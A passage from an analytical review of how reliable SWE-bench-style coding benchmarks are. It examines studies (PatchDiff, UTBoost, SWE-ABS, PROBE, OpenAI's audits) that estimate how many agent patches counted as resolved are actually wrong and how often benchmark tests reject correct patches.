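Learn-by-Interact's patch for sympy-23262 belongs to the largest group. SymPy can turn a mathematical expression into Python code, but it left out the trailing comma that Python requires in a one-element tuple (a fixed list of values), as in `(1,)`. Both patches add the comma, but the reference fix adds it to every tuple, while the agent's patch leaves it out of empty ones.

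Here the agent's patch seems better than the reference fix. Judging by the code that Wang and colleagues print, the reference fix turns an empty tuple into `(,)`, which is not valid Python, whereas the old code correctly produced `()`. If so, the developers introduced a collateral regression that the agent avoided. A differentiating test on this input would still have flagged the agent's patch as divergent.

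Of the 21 patches with extra changes, 13 handle additional situations, such as by treating an input specially or adding a safety check. For example, a patch for sympy-14711, unlike the reference fix, adds a special case for 0 to a function that checks vectors. The other eight change the program's logic, such as how it calculates a value. Handling extra situations can make a program more robust, but it can also go against what users want or introduce new faults.

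In the 16 cases where the two patches had nothing in common, the agent took a different approach from the developers. For django-12858, the developers changed the condition under which Django reports an error, while the agent changed the definition of a class called `IsNull`. In rare cases, the agent made only some of the developers' changes. In matplotlib-22719, both patches suppress a deprecation warning in one function when the data is empty, but the developers' patch also changes a second function.

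Wang and colleagues conclude that agents are more likely to add unneeded changes than to leave out necessary ones. That is true of this sample, but all 77 patches had passed the benchmark's tests. A patch that leaves out something important often fails a fail-to-pass test and never gets into the sample. Fail-to-pass tests don't screen out extra changes in this way. The ratio of 21 to 4 therefore applies to patches that pass the tests, and the ratio among all the patches agents write may be quite different.

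### Twenty-two wrong, four correct, fifty-one undecided

The lead author then judged whether each of the 77 patches was correct, and discussed ambiguous cases with a second author until they agreed. They based their judgments on the issue text, the repository, both patches, the full-suite results and the differentiating tests, and counted a patch as correct if it met the issue's requirements without introducing errors.

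| Verdict | Patches |
|---|---|
| Wrong: breaks behavior unrelated to the issue | 11 (14.3%) |
| Wrong: solves the issue for only some valid inputs | 6 (7.8%) |
| Wrong: includes a harmful change that the fix did not need | 3 (3.9%) |
| Wrong: contains an outright coding error | 2 (2.6%) |
| Correct | 4 (5.2%) |
| Undecided | 51 (66.2%) |

The `Point2D` patch is one of the 11 that break unrelated behavior. Learn-by-Interact's patch for scikit-learn-14496 is a partial fix. The machine-learning library scikit-learn crashed when a user set `min_samples`, a parameter of its OPTICS clustering method, to a fraction between 0 and 1. The agent corrected only some of the affected code, so certain fractions still cause an error.

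In django-15104, the same agent fixed the bug but also made a harmful and unnecessary change. It repeated a line that adds an item to a list, so the list now contains duplicates. CodeStory's patch for sympy-20801 tries to catch an exception under a name it never defined. The missing name causes an error only when the code inside the try block raises an exception, and no test in the benchmark triggers this.

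The three patches with harmful extra changes also break behavior that the issue did not ask to change, so it is reasonable to count them as collateral regressions. With those three included, 14 of the 22 wrong patches are collateral regressions and six are partial fixes.

Eight of the 22 wrong patches contain changes that have no counterpart in the reference fix, so Wang and colleagues advise reviewers to pay particular attention to such changes. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. Eight of the 21 patches with extra changes were wrong, compared with 14 of the other 56.

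Two of the four correct patches diverged because the reference fix included a change unrelated to the issue. The other two diverged only on invalid inputs, for which the program's behavior is undefined. Earlier researchers who generated tests from reference fixes found the same kinds of false alarm.

Many of the 51 undecided patches are probably acceptable, because a divergent patch is harder to prove correct than wrong. One counterexample is enough to show that a patch is wrong, but to call it correct, the reader has to establish that the difference does not matter, and an issue of a few paragraphs rarely settles that. The low number of correct patches therefore does not mean that divergent patches are nearly always wrong.

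CodeStory's patch for matplotlib-25311 is one of these. Python programs can save a Matplotlib plot by *pickling* it, which turns the object into bytes that they can load later. They could not pickle a figure with a draggable legend, because the legend stored a reference to its canvas, the object that displays the figure on the screen. A canvas belongs to an open window and cannot be pickled.

The agent's patch removes the canvas from the legend when Python saves the figure, so the legend has no canvas after loading. The reference fix never stores the canvas in the legend. Instead, the legend gets it from the figure each time, which still works after loading. A test that loads a saved figure and accesses the legend's canvas will distinguish the two patches.

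Wang and colleagues left the case undecided because the issue requires only that pickling work and includes no requirement for the canvas afterwards. They add that setting an attribute that can't be pickled to `None` is a common way to handle such errors.

That is a defensible reading, but someone who knows Matplotlib well might find the case easier to judge. In current versions of the library, the code that handles dragging redraws the figure through this canvas. With the agent's patch, a loaded legend would probably raise an error when a user tried to drag it. People who save a figure with a draggable legend presumably want it to remain draggable, in which case the patch is a partial fix. It would not be a collateral regression, because nobody could save such a figure before.

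The number of undecided cases thus depends partly on who reads them. The two authors did not ask the projects' maintainers, who could probably have settled many of the 51. Better issue texts would also help. OpenAI's annotators had already screened these tasks for clear issues, but an issue can describe the bug clearly and still leave dozens of details about the fix open. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents should learn to notice such gaps and ask the user about them.

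### From 77 patches to 877

The 22 wrong patches make up 28.6% of the sample. To estimate how many of the 877 patches are wrong, Wang and colleagues assume that this share holds for all 260 divergent patches. They then add the 23 patches that failed the full suite without showing a divergence:

(22 / 77) × 260 + 23 ≈ 74 + 23 = 97 patches

The 97 wrong patches are 11.1% of the 877 resolved patches. The three agents attempted 500 tasks each, 1,500 in total, so the wrong patches inflate their average score by 6.5 percentage points. The study gives 11.0% and 6.4 points in its main text and 6.2 points in its abstract, but these differences are too small to matter.

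Applied to the other verdicts, the same calculation divides up all 877 patches:

| Group | Estimated patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Divergent and wrong | 74 | 8.5% |
| Failed the full suite, no divergence found | 23 | 2.6% |
| Divergent and undecided | 172 | 19.6% |
| Divergent and correct | 14 | 1.5% |
| Neither check found anything | 594 | 67.7% |

The estimate of 11% counts every undecided patch as correct. If all of them were wrong, the total would be (73 / 77) × 260 + 23, or about 270 patches, which is 31% of the resolved patches and 18 points of score. The true figure is presumably in between, and probably well below 31%, since many of the undecided differences concern details that no user would care about. But the undecided group is almost twice as large as the group of wrong patches, so how one treats it affects the estimate more than anything else in the calculation.

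The sample is also small. Wang and colleagues give a margin of error of 9.4 percentage points, but that is the margin for a share of 50%. For a share of 28.6%, the margin is about 8.5 points, which puts the estimate between 8.6% and 13.6% of resolved patches. This range assumes a random sample of independent cases. The three agents worked on the same tasks, so several patches can share one vague issue or one mistake, which makes the real uncertainty somewhat larger.

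### How much PatchDiff adds to the full suite

Of the 22 wrong patches in the sample, 11 had already failed the full test suite, so PatchDiff's contribution is smaller than the 260 divergences might suggest. The sample also contains 66 patches that had passed the full suite, and the authors found 11 of them wrong, or one in six. Applying that share to all 215 such patches gives about 36 wrong patches beyond the 68 that the full suite had caught. This brings the total to about 104, or 11.8% of the 877, which is close to the published estimate.

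By this calculation, the developers' existing tests catch about two thirds of the demonstrably wrong patches, without a language model and with little manual review. PatchDiff finds the remaining third, but a person has to read six flagged patches to confirm one error. Benchmark maintainers with a limited budget should run the full suite first. They can then run differentiating tests on the patches that pass, and keep the tests that expose real errors so that no one has to review the same mistake again.

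The same calculation gives estimates for each type of error. Partial fixes come to (6 / 77) × 260, or about 20 patches (2.3%). Collateral regressions come to between 37 and 47, depending on whether the harmful extra changes count. Most of the 23 patches that only the full suite caught are probably also collateral regressions, which would raise the total to 60 to 70, or 7% to 8% of all resolved patches. The underlying counts are tiny, but they suggest that these agents' resolved patches more often broke existing behavior than fixed only part of the issue. This may again reflect which errors the fail-to-pass tests miss.

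### How far the estimate carries

The first author made most of the judgments. The second author helped with cases the first found ambiguous but did not label the sample independently, so we don't know how often two readers would agree. Wu and colleagues describe an older experiment in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 repair patches, with five judging each patch. All five agreed on only 118 patches (62.4%). The verdicts on the 11 patches that failed a developer's test are fairly reliable. The other 11 verdicts depend more on one person's reading, although a differentiating test supports each of them.

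Reading only divergent patches saves a lot of work, but nobody examined the 594 patches for which both checks found nothing. The estimate treats all of them as correct, which is surely too generous, since PatchDiff missed a third of the patches that the developers' tests had shown to be different. This is the main reason to regard 11% as a low estimate. Wu and colleagues report only the direct counts, without extrapolating.

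PatchDiff's small test-writing model, GPT-4o mini, probably contributed to the misses. A stronger model would likely find more divergent patches, so the 29.6% rate depends as much on PatchDiff's use of GPT-4o mini as on the agents. It is less clear how many more errors a stronger model would find. Its tests could uncover more real faults, but they could also try stranger inputs for which nobody has decided what the program should do, and divergences would then rise faster than confirmed errors. Later probes modeled on PatchDiff have the same problem, and divergence rates from different test writers are not comparable.

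The agents date from late 2024, and current models resolve many more of the same tasks. Some of the newly solved tasks are presumably harder and offer more ways to break something, but current models may also break less on the easier tasks, and some may have memorized the reference fixes. Finding out whether the 11% applies to current agents would require repeating the experiment.

PatchDiff also cannot screen incoming patches, because it needs the developers' fix for the same issue and, as Wu and colleagues point out, no such fix exists while the issue is open. A team could instead compare the patched program with the old one. That might have exposed the `Point2D` regression, but it would not catch a partial fix.

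## UTBoost and SWE-ABS: stronger tests applied to leaderboard patches

PatchDiff has to generate new tests for every patch, and someone then has to read the differences it finds. Benchmark developers can instead strengthen each task's tests once and use them to regrade every agent, including future ones, which makes it practical to check thousands of patches. UTBoost (2025) and SWE-ABS (2026), which share the first author Boxi Yu, do this for SWE-bench Verified. But the tests have to cover the agents' mistakes in advance, and a single unfair test counts against every agent that solved the task differently from the software's developers.

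### UTBoost's test generator

UTBoost first uses a language model, GPT-4o, to decide where new tests belong. The model receives the issue, the tests from the developers' pull request and a list of the repository's files, and picks the three files most likely to need a new test. It then picks the relevant classes and functions from an outline that shows only their headers, reads their code and picks lines. UTBoost extracts those lines with ten more on either side, and the model writes tests to go there. It does this 61 times per task, nearly always at settings that make its output more varied.

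UTBoost withholds the reference fix from the model and uses it afterwards as the test oracle. It runs the new tests on the program with the reference fix and on the program with each agent's patch, and flags the task if the results differ. Yu and colleagues then read the tests and patches and decided whether the developers' tests had been too weak. The method needs at least one patch that passes the original tests, so it could not check the 92 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that no agent had resolved at the time.

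One of the weak tests belongs to the task seaborn-3010. Seaborn is a library for statistical charts, and its `PolyFit` class fits a curve to points. The issue asked for it to cope with missing values. In simplified form, the developers and IBM's SWE-1.0 agent did this:

```python
# reference fix: drop each row that lacks x or y
data = data.dropna(subset=["x", "y"])

# agent's patch: drop missing values from each column separately
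x = data["x"].dropna()
y = data["y"].dropna()
if len(x) != len(y): raise ValueError
```

In the developers' test, both columns have the same number of missing values, so the agent's patch passes. UTBoost added a test in which only x has a missing value. The reference fix ignores the incomplete row, while the agent's patch raises an error.

The patch probably has a worse fault that this test does not reveal. If x is missing in one row and y in another, the columns have equal lengths again. The patch would then pair x values with y values from other rows and fit a curve to points that are not in the data. Either way, the patch is a partial fix, since `PolyFit` could not handle missing values before.

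### New tests and parser corrections in UTBoost's total

UTBoost found 36 under-tested tasks, 13 of which belong to both SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified. Yu and colleagues report 345 wrong patches in total, but this figure includes the patches that failed only because of their corrected log parser:

| | Lite | Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Under-tested tasks | 23 | 26 |
| Patches that had passed on those tasks | 599 | 584 |
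| Patches that fail the generated tests | 170 | 92 |
| Patches that fail with the corrected parser | 64 | 79 |
| Patches that fail for either reason | 176 | 169 |

The last row adds up to 345 patches. Subtracting those that fail the generated tests leaves 83 that only the parser correction exposed, 6 on Lite and 77 on Verified. Those 77 are nearly half of the Verified total.

On the tasks that UTBoost had found to be under-tested, its generated tests rejected 28.4% of the patches in Lite and 15.8% in Verified. Going by their published scores, the 45 agents on the Verified leaderboard had about 7,500 resolved patches across all tasks, so the 92 rejected patches are 1.2% of the total. That is far below the 11% that Wang and colleagues estimated from PatchDiff and full test suites. Agents from late 2024 appear in both studies, so UTBoost probably missed most of the errors.

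### SWE-ABS, stage one: tests for the code around the fix

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer model, GPT-5, and gives it more information. GPT-5 reads the issue, the reference fix and the developers' tests, and can run commands in a copy of the repository. Its first task is to write a new test file that covers as many unusual cases as possible and passes with the reference fix.

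A model that can see the reference fix tends to write tests that only that fix can pass. SWE-ABS therefore has the model review its tests and loosen any that depend on exact wording, an order the issue does not require, or other details of the developers' code. In astropy-13033, for example, the issue was a misleading error message about missing table columns. The model first wrote a test that required one exact sentence. The loosened version checks only that the message contains words such as "expected" and "found" and the names of the two columns.

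SWE-ABS then looks for lines near the fix that no test runs. It finds them by *program slicing*, which follows values through the code. Starting from the lines that the reference fix changed, it collects

- F, the lines that use a value set on a changed line, directly or through a few intermediate lines
- B, the lines that set a value used on a changed line, again directly or through a few others
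- E, all lines that can run, which excludes comments and blank lines

The lines worth testing are R = (F ∪ B) ∩ E, meaning those that are in F or B and also in E. If T₁ is the loosened set of tests, the model now produces

T₂ = T₁ ∪ {new tests for the lines in R that no test in T₁ runs}

The calendar program shows what this step can and cannot achieve. Its reference fix might look like this:

```python
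def minutes(text):
    text = text.replace("h", ":")          # changed
    if ":" in text:
        h, m = text.split(":")
        return int(h) * 60 + int(m or 0)   # changed
    return int(text)
```

Every line of the function uses `text` or a value that comes from it, so R is the whole function body. The three existing tests, "1h30", "45" and "1:30", already run all of it. Slicing therefore leads to no new tests, although none of the existing ones checks "2h" or "-15".

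### Stage two: wrong patches that pass

The second stage deals with lines that the tests run but barely check. The model rewrites the reference fix into a *mutant*, a patch meant to be subtly wrong but still pass the developers' tests. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) points out that one wrong patch that passes proves a test is too weak. In the calendar program, a mutant could replace `int(m or 0)` with `int(m)`, which passes all three tests but crashes on "2h". The model would then add a test for "2h".

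A real mutant comes from astropy-14365. The issue asked Astropy to ignore capitalization when it reads a certain type of data file. In these files, the word "NO" marks a missing value. The reference fix converts each word to capitals before comparing it. The mutant accepts only "NO" and "no", but it passes because the developers' tests don't include "No".

SWE-ABS makes at most two mutants per task. Some behave exactly like the reference fix. One differed from it only by a missing comment, although the model had described a change in behavior. Three models therefore vote on whether each mutant is equivalent to the reference fix and whether it is related to the issue. SWE-ABS discards unrelated mutants. The vote on equivalence matched a human's judgment for 98 of 100 sampled mutants.

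The remaining mutants can reveal two kinds of bad test:

- S = {mutants equivalent to the reference fix that fail T₂}, which show that a test is too strict
- W = {mutants not equivalent to it that pass T₂}, which show that a test is missing

Let D be the tests that the mutants in S fail, D′ the loosened versions of those tests, and N the new tests that reject the mutants in W. The final set is

T₃ = (T₂ − D) ∪ D′ ∪ N

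Unlike PatchDiff, SWE-ABS writes its tests without using the agents' patches. It runs those patches against T₃ only after the tests are written.

### A password that is not a string

The issue behind django-10973 asked the developers to simplify how Django starts PostgreSQL's command-line client. The new code was to call Python's `subprocess.run` and pass the database password in an environment variable, `PGPASSWORD`. Environment variables have to be strings, so the reference fix converts the password, and many agents did not:

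```python
env["PGPASSWORD"] = str(passwd)   # reference fix
env["PGPASSWORD"] = passwd        # agents' patches
```

The developers' test uses the string "secret" as the password. SWE-ABS added a test with the integer 123456. The reference fix converts it to the string "123456", while the agents' patches leave it as an integer, which would cause an error in `subprocess.run`. Twenty-five patches that had passed the old tests fail the new one.

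Yu, Cao and colleagues count all 25 patches as wrong, but this is debatable. The issue was about simplifying the code and did not ask for numeric passwords. Django's old code could not handle them either, because it escaped special characters in the password with a method that only strings have. The patches broke nothing that used to work. They are partial fixes if Django should accept numeric passwords, and otherwise the difference is harmless. Wang and colleagues left many differences of this kind undecided.

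### One in five passing patches rejected

Yu, Cao and colleagues ran new tests on the 11,041 resolved patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025. Of these patches, 2,184 (19.78%) failed. At least one patch failed on 251 of the 500 tasks. Generating the tests cost about $1,250, far less than paying people to read all the patches.

The total includes 501 rejections from 53 tasks whose tests were so closely tied to the reference fix that the authors had to correct them by hand. Without those tasks, 1,683 patches fail, or 15.2% of the 11,041.

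The agents' scores fell by an average of 14.56 percentage points. The leader, TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code, fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. All 30 agents changed rank, but their original scores were only 8.4 points apart, so small changes in score could reorder them. UTBoost's tests changed 24 ranks by rejecting only 105 patches. The correlation between the old and new rankings is more informative than the number of changed ranks. It would be 1 if the order had stayed the same, and it was 0.98 with UTBoost's tests and 0.82 with SWE-ABS's. The order therefore changed noticeably, but good agents mostly stayed near the top.

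The agent program seems to matter as much as the model. Claude 4.5 Sonnet lost 22.9% of its resolved patches in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal program that gives the model only a command line, and 14.4% in the Sonar Foundation Agent. GPT-5 lost 25.2% in mini-SWE-agent and 14.8% in OpenHands, although its settings may have differed. These gaps could arise because some programs make the model check its work more thoroughly, but the study does not test this.

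### The same patches under four sets of tests

The share of patches that fail depends heavily on who writes the tests. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe to Generate*, built a similar tool called PROBE. It also makes wrong versions of the reference fix and writes tests to reject them, but it filters the tests differently. It rewrites the reference fix without changing its behavior, for example by renaming variables or restructuring loops, and drops any test that a rewritten version fails. A language model then removes tests that still depend on details of the developers' code. These checks eliminated 23% of the candidate tests. Li and colleagues also reran UTBoost with a newer model, GPT-5 mini. For five agents, both studies report a score with UTBoost's tests as well as with their own:

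| Agent | Original score | UTBoost, as run for SWE-ABS | UTBoost with GPT-5 mini | PROBE | SWE-ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE + Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 77.8% | 75.6% | 72.4% | 62.2% |
| live-SWE-agent + Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 76.8% | 75.4% | 71.4% | 65.4% |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 75.6% | 73.4% | 68.8% | 61.2% |
| EPAM AI/Run + Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 76.2% | 74.6% | 69.4% | 63.8% |
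| ACoder | 76.4% | 75.8% | 74.6% | 69.0% | 61.8% |

UTBoost's results differ by a factor of two to four between the two runs. Yu, Cao and colleagues emphasize that SWE-ABS strengthened 25 times as many tasks as UTBoost, but some of that advantage probably comes from SWE-ABS's newer model.

PROBE rejected 329 patches from ten agents, about 8.5% of the patches that had counted as resolving their tasks. Li and colleagues read 66 of these and judged all of them invalid, though they describe one rejection as ambiguous. This makes PROBE's lower figure better supported than SWE-ABS's. However, PROBE found usable tests for only 211 tasks, so the additional patches SWE-ABS rejects could still be wrong.

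PROBE misses errors too. The UTBoost rerun rejected 129 patches from the same ten agents, and only 14 of them were among the 329 that PROBE rejected. If both tools had rejected patches at random, they would have shared about 11. The small overlap may be partly due to which tasks each tool found tests for, but if each tool had caught most of the wrong patches, they would have shared far more.

### Harder tasks, and which stage does the work

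Yu, Cao and colleagues also applied SWE-ABS to 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that covers four programming languages. For 97 of the tasks (64.7%), at least one patch previously counted as resolved failed the stronger tests. Scores on the sample fell by an average of 16.46 points. They conclude that a benchmark can be hard for agents and still have weak tests.

That conclusion seems right, but 64.7% is not directly comparable with the 50.2% on Verified. The Pro sample includes only tasks that at least one agent had resolved, while the 500 Verified tasks include some that no agent had resolved, which have no passing patches for a new test to reject. On the other hand, the Pro leaderboard had 13 agents instead of 30, so each task had fewer patches that could fail. The results also varied by language, from 49 of 65 tasks in Python to 2 of 11 in TypeScript.

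An ablation, in which the authors left out parts of the method, shows where the gains on Verified come from:

| Tests | Tasks where a resolved patch fails | Average drop in score |
|---|---|---|
| Initial tests only | 190 | 10.34 points |
| With tests for uncovered lines | 198 | 11.30 points |
| With tests from mutants as well | 251 | 14.56 points |

About 70% of the drop comes from asking a capable model for more tests. Mutants add 53 tasks and 3.26 points. Slicing and coverage add only eight tasks and about one point. This fits the calendar example, where a test can run a faulty line without using an input that triggers the fault.

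### How many of the rejected patches broke something

The study does not separate collateral regressions from partial fixes. Yu, Cao and colleagues did classify 100 rejected patches by hand:

| Type of error | Patches |
|---|---|
| Logic error | 47 |
| Incomplete fix | 35 |
| Wrong data type | 7 |
| Mishandled boundary case, such as an empty input | 6 |
| Off by one | 1 |
| Other | 4 |

It is tempting to read the 35 incomplete fixes as partial fixes and the rest as damage. But these categories describe what kind of mistake the agent made, not whether the behavior worked before. Four of the study's own examples show how little the two have to do with each other:

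| Task and type of error | Before any patch | Reference fix | Agent's patch | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| django-16527, logic error | button hidden from some users who should see it | shown | still hidden | partial fix |
| sympy-12489, incomplete fix | some operations return the wrong class | right class | still wrong in places | partial fix |
| sphinx-8265, boundary case | `A[()]` apparently printed correctly | `A[()]` | `A[]` | collateral regression |
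| django-10973, data type | error on a numeric password | accepted | error | partial fix or harmless |

In django-16527, the "Save as new" button in Django's administration pages depended on permission to change an object, when it should have depended on permission to add one. The agent's patch required both permissions. This is a logic error, but users who could add objects and not change them couldn't see the button before the patch either, so the bug remains for them. In sphinx-8265, the agent's patch made Sphinx, a documentation tool, print a valid Python expression as an invalid one.

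The boundaries between the categories are also unclear. In their ICML 2026 slides, Yu, Cao and colleagues revise the count to 46 logic errors, 29 incomplete fixes, 13 wrong data types and 12 boundary cases. The readers' agreement score was 0.67, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Neither count supports even a rough estimate of how much of the 19.78% is collateral regression.

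Every patch that SWE-ABS rejects fails a test that the reference fix passes. Running that test on the unpatched program would show whether the patch introduced the failure. If the unpatched program also fails, the agent left something unfixed, but if it passes, the agent changed behavior that the developers preserved, and a reader can decide whether the change matters. The new tests are public, so other researchers could do this without generating their own.

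### Damage outside the edited function

SWE-ABS is also more likely to find partial fixes than collateral regressions, because each of its steps starts from the issue or the reference fix. It first prompts a model for tests that reproduce the issue. It uses a vote on relevance to discard mutants that break something unrelated. It limits slicing to the function or class that the reference fix changed, because following values through a whole repository would take too much computation.

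In the calendar program, the slice contains only code inside `minutes`, so it leaves out a reminder function that calls `minutes("-15")`. A test of `minutes` itself could still catch the lost minus sign, but only if the model happens to include a negative number. The coverage report does not show that this case is untested, because "45" already runs the line that handles "-15".

Yu, Cao and colleagues acknowledge that they may miss faults that cross between modules. The slice also follows the developers' edits, not the agent's, so if an agent also rewrites a function that the developers left alone, nothing directs a test there. Wang and colleagues traced 21 of their 77 sampled divergences to such extra changes.

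Li and colleagues describe an example of this kind of damage in django-11276. The developers changed how the function `escape` encodes special characters for web pages. They also updated `urlize`, which turns web addresses into links and has to undo that encoding first. An agent called Trae updated only `escape`, so `urlize` still decoded the old encoding and could produce faulty links. The patch passed because the existing tests checked only the output of `escape`.

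The links worked before the patch, so this is a collateral regression, even though it looks like an incomplete fix. PROBE caught it with a test that passes text through both functions and checks the resulting link. But PROBE, too, makes its wrong versions only within the functions that the reference fix changed, and `urlize` was one of them. If the developers had fixed the bug without changing `urlize`, neither PROBE nor SWE-ABS would have had a particular reason to test it.

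## Correct patches rejected: audits of tests and reference fixes

Stronger tests catch more wrong patches, but they can also reject correct ones. In the calendar program, the reference fix raises an error on "1H30" and the agent's patch returns 90. A test generator that uses the reference fix as its oracle could write a test that expects the error. The agent's patch would fail that test for accepting a capital letter, even though the issue doesn't require lowercase.

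If a benchmark's original tests are too strict, agents' scores will be too low because some correct patches won't count as resolved. When researchers recheck resolved patches with added tests that are too strict, they overestimate how many of those patches are wrong.

### How a correct patch can fail

Some tests use inputs that the function was never meant to handle. Ye, Martinez and Monperrus (2019), in *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale*, describe a case in Commons Math, a Java library. Its root finder searches an interval for a point where a function equals zero. In simplified form, with `yMin` and `yMax` as the function's values at the two ends:

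```java
if (Math.abs(yMin) <= accuracy) return min;   // close enough to a root
if (Math.abs(yMax) <= accuracy) return max;

// reference fix
if (yMin * yMax > 0) throw error;

// repair tool's patch
verifyBracketing(min, max, f);   // error unless the signs are opposite
```

The tool's patch and the reference fix both reject an interval if the function has the same sign at both ends. A randomly generated test set the accuracy to about −1397, and the tool's patch raised an error where the reference fix did not. One end of the interval was probably an exact root. The program normally returns such a root immediately, but no absolute value is below −1397, so it went on to the sign checks, where the two patches treat zero differently. The difference is harmless because a negative accuracy is meaningless, which the test generator could not infer from the variable's name as a programmer might.

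Other tests enforce incidental behavior of the reference fix. In the task pytest-7205, the testing framework pytest crashed when printing binary data under a strict Python setting. The developers fixed this with a function that safely converts the data to text, and they limited the text to 42 characters. The function's default limit is 240, and the issue did not specify a limit. Yu and colleagues report that SWE-ABS nevertheless generated a test that fails if the text is longer than 42 characters.

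Tests can also check requirements that the issue text leaves out. In pylint-4551, a user wanted Pylint's class diagrams to include Python type hints. The developers put part of their solution in a new function called `get_annotation`, and their test file imports it by name. OpenAI points out that the issue never mentions this name. A patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails before any test in the file can run.

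The description of the task sympy-18199 omits whole features that the tests check. The original pull request fixed three issues with `nthroot_mod`, which finds roots in modular arithmetic, but the task describes only one of them, a missing root at zero. A patch that adds this root fully resolves the described issue but fails the tests for the other two. Whether the patch counts as complete or partial depends on whether it is judged against the issue or the pull request.

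### What 53 over-strict tasks can tell us

The 53 tasks whose SWE-ABS tests Yu and colleagues had to correct by hand had tests of this kind, like the one with the 42-character limit. They call 53 out of 500, or 10.6%, a false-negative rate, but it is a share of tasks. The false-rejection rate for patches would be

(correct patches that the tests reject) / (all correct patches)

and inspecting the tests supplies neither number. The agents had about 22 passing patches per task on average (11,041 / 500). An over-strict test might reject all of them, or none if every agent happened to make the same choice as the developers. The 10.6% also describes the tests before correction, so it is not an error rate for the regrading.

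Some over-strictness may have survived the correction. In 45 of the 53 corrected tasks (85%), at least one resolved patch still fails, compared with 206 of the other 447 (46%). The corrected tasks also have more rejected patches, 9.5 per task compared with 3.8. These differences could also arise because a strict test is easier to notice when it rejects many patches, so the inspection may have picked out tasks with many failures. But the inspection also let through the debatable numeric-password test in django-10973, so I would treat 53 as a minimum for the number of tasks with over-strict tests.

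Measuring false rejections directly requires patches known to be correct. Developers' own fixes can't be used to check tests built from those fixes, because they pass by construction, but they can be used to check other methods. Wu and colleagues describe such an experiment with PATCH-SIM, which rejects patches that change too much about how the program runs on tests it passed before the patch. It kept all 29 correct patches in a sample from repair tools but rejected 16 of 194 developers' fixes (8.2%). In a later study of ten repair tools, the number of cases in which a tool's top-ranked patch was correct fell from 176 to 127 after filtering with PATCH-SIM.

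### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

The developers who screened SWE-bench Verified in 2024 had looked specifically for tests that reject valid solutions. OpenAI returned to the problem in its 2026 audit. It selected 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. A further team checked any problem that an engineer reported. The counts below follow from OpenAI's percentages:

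| Finding | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests enforce implementation details | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests check functions that the description does not mention | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other flaws | 7 | 5.1% |
| No material flaw found | 56 | 40.6% |

The audit found flaws in 82 of 138 tasks, or 59.4%. This share can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed, and unfair tests make models fail, so flawed tasks were more likely to be in the sample. The audit does establish that at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks (16.4%) are flawed. The other 362 tasks probably have fewer flaws of this sort, but some may have overly strict tests that went unnoticed because o3 always happened to choose the same design as the developers.

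The best model in the study by Goel and colleagues resolved 447 of the 500 tasks. Even if all 53 unresolved tasks were among the 82 flawed ones, the model must have resolved at least 29 flawed tasks. OpenAI's description of the flawed tasks as extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person therefore can't be true of all of them when models actually take the test.

Memorization may explain some of this. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One was django-14725, whose tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the issue does not explicitly request. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. A model that passes this way may also reproduce much of the reference fix, so PatchDiff and similar tools would find fewer differences.

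### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI initially recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. SWE-bench Pro's creators had added requirements and interface descriptions to the issue texts, which should have prevented many of these unfair failures. OpenAI then audited the 731 public tasks and withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

An automated filter examined the task descriptions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. AI agents investigated each one several times, with a researcher making the final judgment, and five software engineers reviewed each one separately. The agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

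These percentages have a better denominator than the 59.4%, because the filter covered the whole public set. Calculating them still requires assuming that all 445 unflagged tasks are sound. The engineers reviewed only flagged tasks, so the audit cannot show how many flaws the filter missed or how often the engineers would have called a sound task broken.

The 30% includes tasks with misleading descriptions and tasks whose tests are so weak that incomplete fixes pass, so it is also not the share of tasks that reject correct patches. The engineers chose weak tests as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), and the agent-assisted review did so for 4.1% (about 30). Overly strict tests lower an agent's score and weak tests raise it, so we can't tell from a single count of broken tasks whether the score is too high or too low.

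*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish an audit trail that includes the hidden requirements the tests assume and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. Readers could then see how much the flawed tasks affect each agent's score.

### Random tests against older labels

Researchers in automated program repair had already faced this problem. They often decided whether a patch was correct by reading it and comparing it with the human fix. Ye and colleagues used random testing to check those decisions. They collected 638 patches that 14 repair tools had written for Defects4J, a collection of bugs from Java projects. The tools' developers or other researchers had labeled 257 of the patches correct and 381 wrong.

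For each bug, two test generators, EvoSuite and Randoop, ran the program with the human fix on many inputs and recorded the results as expected outcomes. A patch that fails any of these tests behaves differently from the human fix. Of the 381 patches labeled wrong, 274 (72%) failed at least one test, as did 16 of the 257 labeled correct.

Ye and colleagues examined the 16 alarms and concluded that ten of the patches were wrong. The researchers who had originally labeled those patches correct agreed in every case. Two of the ten were for the same text-formatting bug. The developers had fixed it by inserting `next(pos)`, which moves to the next character, inside an `if` block. A repair tool inserted the same statement one or two lines earlier, outside the block, so the program ran it every time and ran out of memory on some inputs. Such an error is easy to miss when reading three nearly identical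 patches.

The other six alarms were false. One came from the negative accuracy in the root finder, and two came from patches that raised the right exception from a different function. Another patch returned 15.104412573075518 where the human fix returned 15.104412573075516, because the developers had also added a table of precomputed values. In the last two cases, the human fix was imperfect. In one of them, the tool's patch reported an illegal value that the human fix silently ignored, so the tool's patch was arguably better.

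The false-alarm rate depends heavily on the denominator:

| Denominator | False alarms | Rate |
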